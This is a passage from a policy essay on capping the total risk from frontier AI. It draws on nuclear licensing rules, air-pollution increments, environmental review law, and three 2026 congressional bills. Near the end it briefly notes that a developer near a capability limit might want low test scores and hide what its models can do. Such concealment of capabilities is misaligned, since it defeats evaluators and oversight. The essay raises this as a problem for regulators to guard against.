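Competition authorities can block a merger that would leave one supplier in control of a market. They can do less about a supplier that, as in the example, wins every customer because its product is better. Labour and tax law can address job losses better than any review of a model can. If an employer replaces 500 clerks with AI, the model has not failed, and blocking it would achieve little when a rival's model can do the same work. Unemployment insurance and retraining help the clerks whichever model the employer chose. Arbel and colleagues are right that such laws leave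 gaps, but a licensing agency with expertise in testing models is poorly suited to deciding how many clerks a country should employ.

Rules for the whole technology can also burden harmless uses. Kaminski warns that a single set of rules for very different systems will regulate some too much and others too little. Suppose 100,000 businesses start using AI in a new context each year, and a licence costs each of them $5,000. They would spend $500 million a year on licences, mostly for uses such as stock lists and holiday bookings. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation is not a ban and that a licensing agency could readily permit valuable, low-risk uses. But the agency would still have to examine each application to find out whether the use was low-risk.

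A narrower duty would address shared dependence at lower cost. Banks, hospitals, power companies and other essential services would report which models they rely on and prove that they can work for a day without those models. A supervisor could then see when too many services depended on the same model. This duty would not protect anyone from manipulation or a slow loss of trust, which involve no outage to prepare for, so the case for rules on the models themselves is stronger for those harms.

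## Limiting increments under a ceiling on total risk

A regulator can limit how far small increases add up by allowing them only while total risk stays within a ceiling. In the running example, a cap of five deaths per model allowed twenty releases to raise the yearly toll from 130 to 230. If the law also set a ceiling of 150, four such releases would reach it, and the regulator would refuse the fifth.

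Write c for the cap on each release and T for the ceiling. The most that a new model may add is then

allowance = c or T − R(S), whichever is smaller.

The allowance can also shrink gradually. If each release may use only a quarter of the remaining room, the first may add 5 deaths, the second 3.75 and the third about 2.8, and twenty releases would bring the toll to just under 150. Later developers always have some room, but they have to prove that their models stay within ever smaller limits, and uplift trials are bad at detecting such small increases. Once the total is above the ceiling, the regulator can approve only models that don't raise the total.

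### Two nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a rule of this kind when the operator of a nuclear plant wants to change its design or procedures, for example by testing some valves less often. The current version of the rule, Regulatory Guide 1.174, is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The operator estimates how often the reactor core would suffer damage with and without the change. The NRC looks at both the increase and the plant's total. Counted in core-damage accidents per million years of running one reactor, the bands are:

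- less than 1 added: the NRC will consider the change whatever the total
- 1 to 10 added: the NRC will consider it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100
- more than 10 added: the NRC will not normally consider it.

Suppose plant P has a total risk of 30 and plant Q, an older design, has a total risk of 250. Both operators propose the same three changes.

| Accidents the change adds | Plant P (30) | Plant Q (250) |
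|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Considered | Considered, but the focus should be on lowering the total |
| 4 | Considered | Not considered |
| 20 | Not normally considered | Not normally considered |

The allowance drops from ten to one when a plant's total passes 100. A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can protect themselves. An operator whose change falls within these limits must still show that the plant keeps several layers of protection and enough safety margin, and must monitor the results.

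Plant Q's operator could still make the middle change by combining it with an improvement, such as a backup pump that prevents six accidents per million years, for a net reduction of two. The NRC accepts such packages, but it doesn't want operators to offset an increase in more likely accidents with a decrease in very unlikely ones, such as those from earthquakes. An AI regulator would need a similar restriction, or a developer could offset a higher risk of bioweapons with better medical advice.

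In the lowest band, a hundred changes that each add 0.9 would take plant P from 30 to 120, and the operator would never have to show that the total was below 100. The NRC deals with this mainly by keeping a tally of changes. The plant's risk model should already include earlier changes, and the operator should report any that it doesn't yet include. But the guide sets no total at which very small increases must stop. The NRC (1997) had earlier considered a firmer principle, under which the cumulative effect of the increases also had to be small and could not take a plant past the agency's safety goals.

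In July 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would partly close this gap. Operators may already make some changes without asking first, if the changes make accidents no more than minimally more likely. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them show this with numerical risk estimates. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), each such change would have to add less than 0.5 accidents per million years, and the plant's total would have to stay below 100. The ceiling would apply even to the smallest changes, which makes sense when no official reviews them in advance. But plant P's operator could make about 140 of them and more than triple the plant's risk. The committee, which advises the NRC, supported the proposal overall.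 It warned that operators would have little guidance for judging whether a change keeps enough layers of protection and safety margin, and recommended that early audits concentrate on this.

The nuclear ceiling applies to each plant, not to the country as a whole. A hundred reactors at the limit would average one core-damage accident every 100 years, and 400 would average one every 25 years. A ceiling for each AI developer would likewise let total risk grow with the number of developers.

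### Using up clean air

Congress set both kinds of limit for air pollution in 1977. National standards cap the concentration of each major pollutant. Areas with cleaner air than the standards require also have an "increment", which limits how much dirtier the air may become after a baseline date. For nitrogen dioxide, the national limit is a yearly average of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and the increment is 25 in most areas and 2.5 in large national parks and wilderness areas. An area's baseline date is the day a company first submits a complete application for a large new source there. After that date, growth in emissions from small sources, including traffic, also uses up the increment.

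In a hypothetical valley, the concentration on the baseline date is 40, and an increment of 25 allows it to rise to 65, far below the national limit of 100. A power station adds 12, a cement works adds 9 and new traffic adds 2, which leaves 2. A refinery that would add 7 can't get a permit unless its owner cuts its emissions or pays someone else to cut theirs. In a second valley, the baseline is 88. The increment would allow a rise to 113, but the national limit stops growth at 100, so only 12 is available, and the same power station would use all of it.

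Regulators assess each new plant against air quality on the baseline date rather than last year's, so pollution added since the baseline still counts. A 2023 baseline for AI would work the same way if regulators added up the risk from everything developers had released since then.

The Environmental Protection Agency once tried to exempt small contributors from a full analysis of their combined effect with other sources. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down part of the exemption for fine particles, after the agency conceded that it was too rigid. If an area has almost no increment left, even a very small addition can exceed the limit. The NRC's lowest band has the same problem, but operators there must at least report earlier changes.

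Where the air already violates a national standard, a large new plant can still open if its owner arranges to cut emissions elsewhere by more than the plant will add. In the areas with the worst ozone, the law can require cuts of 1.5 tonnes for every tonne added. An AI regulator would find this harder to copy because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model to make room for a new one. A developer could instead pay for other protection, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the regulator would have to estimate how many deaths the screening prevents.

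### Adding up effects without a ceiling

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires officials to add up environmental effects but sets no limit on the total. Federal agencies must study the effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that has done the study properly may approve a project even if it is harmful.

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that agencies must consider pending proposals together if they would have a cumulative effect on a region. Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that also covered past projects and foreseeable future ones. The Council wrote that effects could be "individually minor but collectively significant". If ten projects each took 3% of a river's summer flow, the agency reviewing the last one had to report a combined loss of 30%,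 but it could still approve the project.

The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. A federal appeals court later concluded that the council never had the authority to issue binding rules. A few months after that ruling, in February 2025, the council announced that it was withdrawing all its regulations under the Act, effective that April. Agencies now follow the Act itself and their own procedures.

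On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the required study further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Federal officials had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had ruled that they should have looked more closely at the extra drilling and refining the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent, though three of the eight justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, and that judges should largely defer to agencies on how far a study should go. Agencies may still examine cumulative effects, but opponents of a project will find it much harder to win a lawsuit over an agency's failure to do so.

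A regulator reviewing one project can't foresee everything others will do because of it, so some limit on the study is reasonable. But a similar limit in an AI law could exclude the most dangerous combinations. In the earlier example, an AI model and a laboratory tool together caused 43 more deaths a year than the sum of their separate effects. If the regulator treated the tool as a separate project, its review of the model would leave out those 43 deaths.

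### Who keeps the tally, and who gets the room?

A ceiling for AI would need a measure of total risk, someone to keep the tally, and a rule for sharing what remains. The American programme against acid rain had all three. From 1995 it capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, using instruments in the chimneys to measure the gas, and the government kept the tally. Existing plants got most of the permits free, while new plants had to buy theirs from others. No comparable instrument measures the risk from an AI model.

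No single developer could track the total risk from AI, because it would need rivals' confidential test results, incident reports, and intelligence about attackers. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but it can't inspect its rivals or make them comply. A government agency could get much of this information if it had the legal power to demand it and staff who understood it.

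The simplest way to allocate the room left under the ceiling is first come, first served, which is how states commonly allocate permitted increases in air pollution. This would be a bad rule for AI because it would reward developers for releasing models quickly. It would also protect old models from safer new ones, a problem Peter Huber complained about with other technologies. Equal shares would remove the reward for speed, but every new company would reduce everyone else's share. An auction would favour large developers because the room would go to whoever could pay most, but it would at least make them pay for the risk.

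Overlap makes any of these rules harder to apply. In the running example, today's models and the new one together add 32 deaths a year. Today's models alone would add 30, and the new model alone would add 28. If the regulator charged each side for its stand-alone risk, the charges would cover 58 deaths. If it charged for increments, they would cover only 6, because today's models add 4 deaths when the new model is already in use, and the new model adds 2 when today's models are.

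One solution is to average over the possible orders of arrival. Today's models add 30 deaths if they come first and 4 if they come second, an average of 17. The new model adds 28 or 2, an average of 15. The averages sum to 32, so the regulator counts every death once. Economists call each average a Shapley value. This method divides the total fairly, but it doesn't predict what a ban would achieve, because withdrawing the new model would still save only two lives.

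Countries would also have to share the room under the ceiling. If the United States set a ceiling of 150 and a foreign laboratory published a model that took the toll from 130 to 145, American developers would have room for only 5 more deaths. They could reasonably complain that someone else's release had used up most of the room. Congress could raise the ceiling, but a ceiling that rises after every foreign release amounts to a competitor baseline. Without an agreement between countries, a national ceiling can limit what a country's own developers add but can't guarantee that the total stays below it.

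### Risk thresholds and risk budgets

Regulators in other industries already state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of British nuclear regulation, in which a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set out when severe risks would be intolerable, but most of the thresholds they have published since concern capabilities.

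The paper recommends working backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept ten more deaths a year from some kind of attack, and expects 20 attempts a year that would each kill 100 people if they succeeded. AI may then raise the chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (20 × 100), or half a percentage point. Experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that much help, and a model with a higher score would need stronger safeguards. If five developers' models each raised the chance separately, each could raise it by only a tenth of a point. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the same threshold would allow 100 more deaths a year.

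*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set such limits, because somebody has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how cautious to be about uncertain estimates. It also warns that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. To address this, Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance that society has set in advance. The regulator would have to compare the developers' combined results with that tolerance, because otherwise ten developers could each use all of it.

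*CENTRY* proposes continual accounting of one AI system's risk after its release. It divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each a budget. Suppose the budgets are 2, 1 and 3 units, and the estimated risks are 1, 0.5 and 4. The model is over its budget, but the total of 5.5 is below the limit of 6, so the system passes. Software would monitor the system in use, update the estimates, and adjust the system if a risk grew too large.

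This could catch changes that a test before release would miss. However, the budgets cover only one system, and the division into three parts is a working approximation that absorbs any interactions between the parts. The framework also can't determine how bad a harm is or how much risk is acceptable, so people have to supply both before its mathematical guarantees can be stated in deaths or dollars. A national regulator could use the same kind of ledger with developers in place of components, but it would first have to solve the problem of overlap.

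### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that the original bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both Trahan's and Schiff's bills would rely on independent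 organisations for testing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released an outline of the Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Celeste Maloy is the Act's only Republican sponsor.

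Approving models individually, as in the MONITOR Act, would limit total risk only if officials considered the models already in use when they judged a new one. A provision of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to limiting total risk. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include computing power. The Center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

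A limit on growth slows the rise in capabilities but doesn't cap their total. Claude Mythos Preview gained about eight points on an index of capabilities in two months. If the centre had set a limit of 12 points a year, the developer would have had to spread that gain over eight months. Testers and people who defend computer networks would have had six more months to prepare, which could be very valuable. But over five years, the limit would still have allowed a rise of 60 points. A limit on computing power would also allow larger gains as training methods improved.

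Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry and is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that a government could enforce a pause on AI that improves itself. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether it would count as self-improvement if engineers used a coding agent to improve their training software, or if the agent ran experiments and chose the best results. A limit on growth avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to the result, whatever share of the work AI did. But a developer close to its limit would want low test scores, so government evaluators would have to make sure that it wasn't hiding what its models could do.

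The timing is also poor, because Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace before Mythos, capabilities would rise by nearly 24 points on the same index in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but for the first year and a half there would be no limit on how fast capabilities could rise.

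### Measuring the total

A ceiling on total risk brings back the uncertainty that made incremental regulation attractive. If estimates of the toll in the running example range from 110 to 400, a regulator can't say whether it is above or below the ceiling of 150. Supporters of a ceiling can't consistently argue that total risk is too uncertain to regulate and also propose a legal limit that assumes it can be measured accurately.

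Rough estimates settle some cases. A total between 110 and 400 is clearly above a ceiling of 100 and below one of 1,000. If the ceiling is 150, the legislature has to decide which estimate in that range the regulator should use. If the regulator uses the top of the range, it will refuse every model that adds risk until the estimates improve. If it uses the bottom, it may keep approving models long after the true total has passed 150. The NRC mostly compares average estimates with its limits, treats the limits as approximate, and examines proposals more closely the nearer they come to them.

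The nuclear guide also exempts operators from calculating total risk when an increase is very small, and the NRC expects fewer uncertainties to matter when an operator estimates only a change. This supports the argument that increments are easier to estimate than totals, at least for a machine that engineers understand well. The NRC could have allowed larger increases, but it still chose to permit only small ones because of the uncertainties and because safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

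Nuclear engineers can also compare their estimates with experience. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about 250 per million reactor-years, more than twice the American limit for a single plant. The comparison is crude, because the reactors had different designs and three of the five failed in one disaster, but it is a good reason not to accept calculated totals without question. There is no comparable record for checking estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

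A limit on additions since a fixed date needs less information than a limit on total risk. In the first valley, officials can calculate the effect of the power station, the cement works and the traffic without knowing exactly how clean the air was on that date. An AI law could likewise limit the harm that models have added since 2023, regardless of how much harm was occurring then. This could work fairly well for accidents, but less well for attacks, because the added deaths still depend on the unknown number of attempts.

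Regulators could also track outcomes they can measure. Reported losses from online fraud would be a reasonable basis for a ceiling on fraud, provided officials accepted that some of the change in losses had nothing to do with AI. Counting incidents doesn't work for rare disasters, because ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with an annual probability as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Near misses are more informative because they are more common, but only if companies report them honestly.

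Capability scores are better for early warning because they appear before any harm does, but better defences can lower total risk while scores rise. The most useful single measure for misuse may be what the best open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed. It indicates how much help any attacker with the right hardware can get, which no later decision can reduce. Regulators can measure it without a developer's cooperation. It would not cover loss of control inside a company, or closed models with weak safeguards.

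Emergency powers don't require an estimate of total risk. During most of the trading day, American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, without anyone estimating how likely a crash is. An AI law could similarly suspend a model if, for example, testers found that it could carry out a major cyberattack by itself. The law should set the trigger in advance, because officials who have to invent one during a crisis may act as arbitrarily as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. But a dangerous ability may go unnoticed for months, unlike a fall in a share index, which everyone can see within seconds. For models with open weights, the trigger also has to apply before the weights are published.
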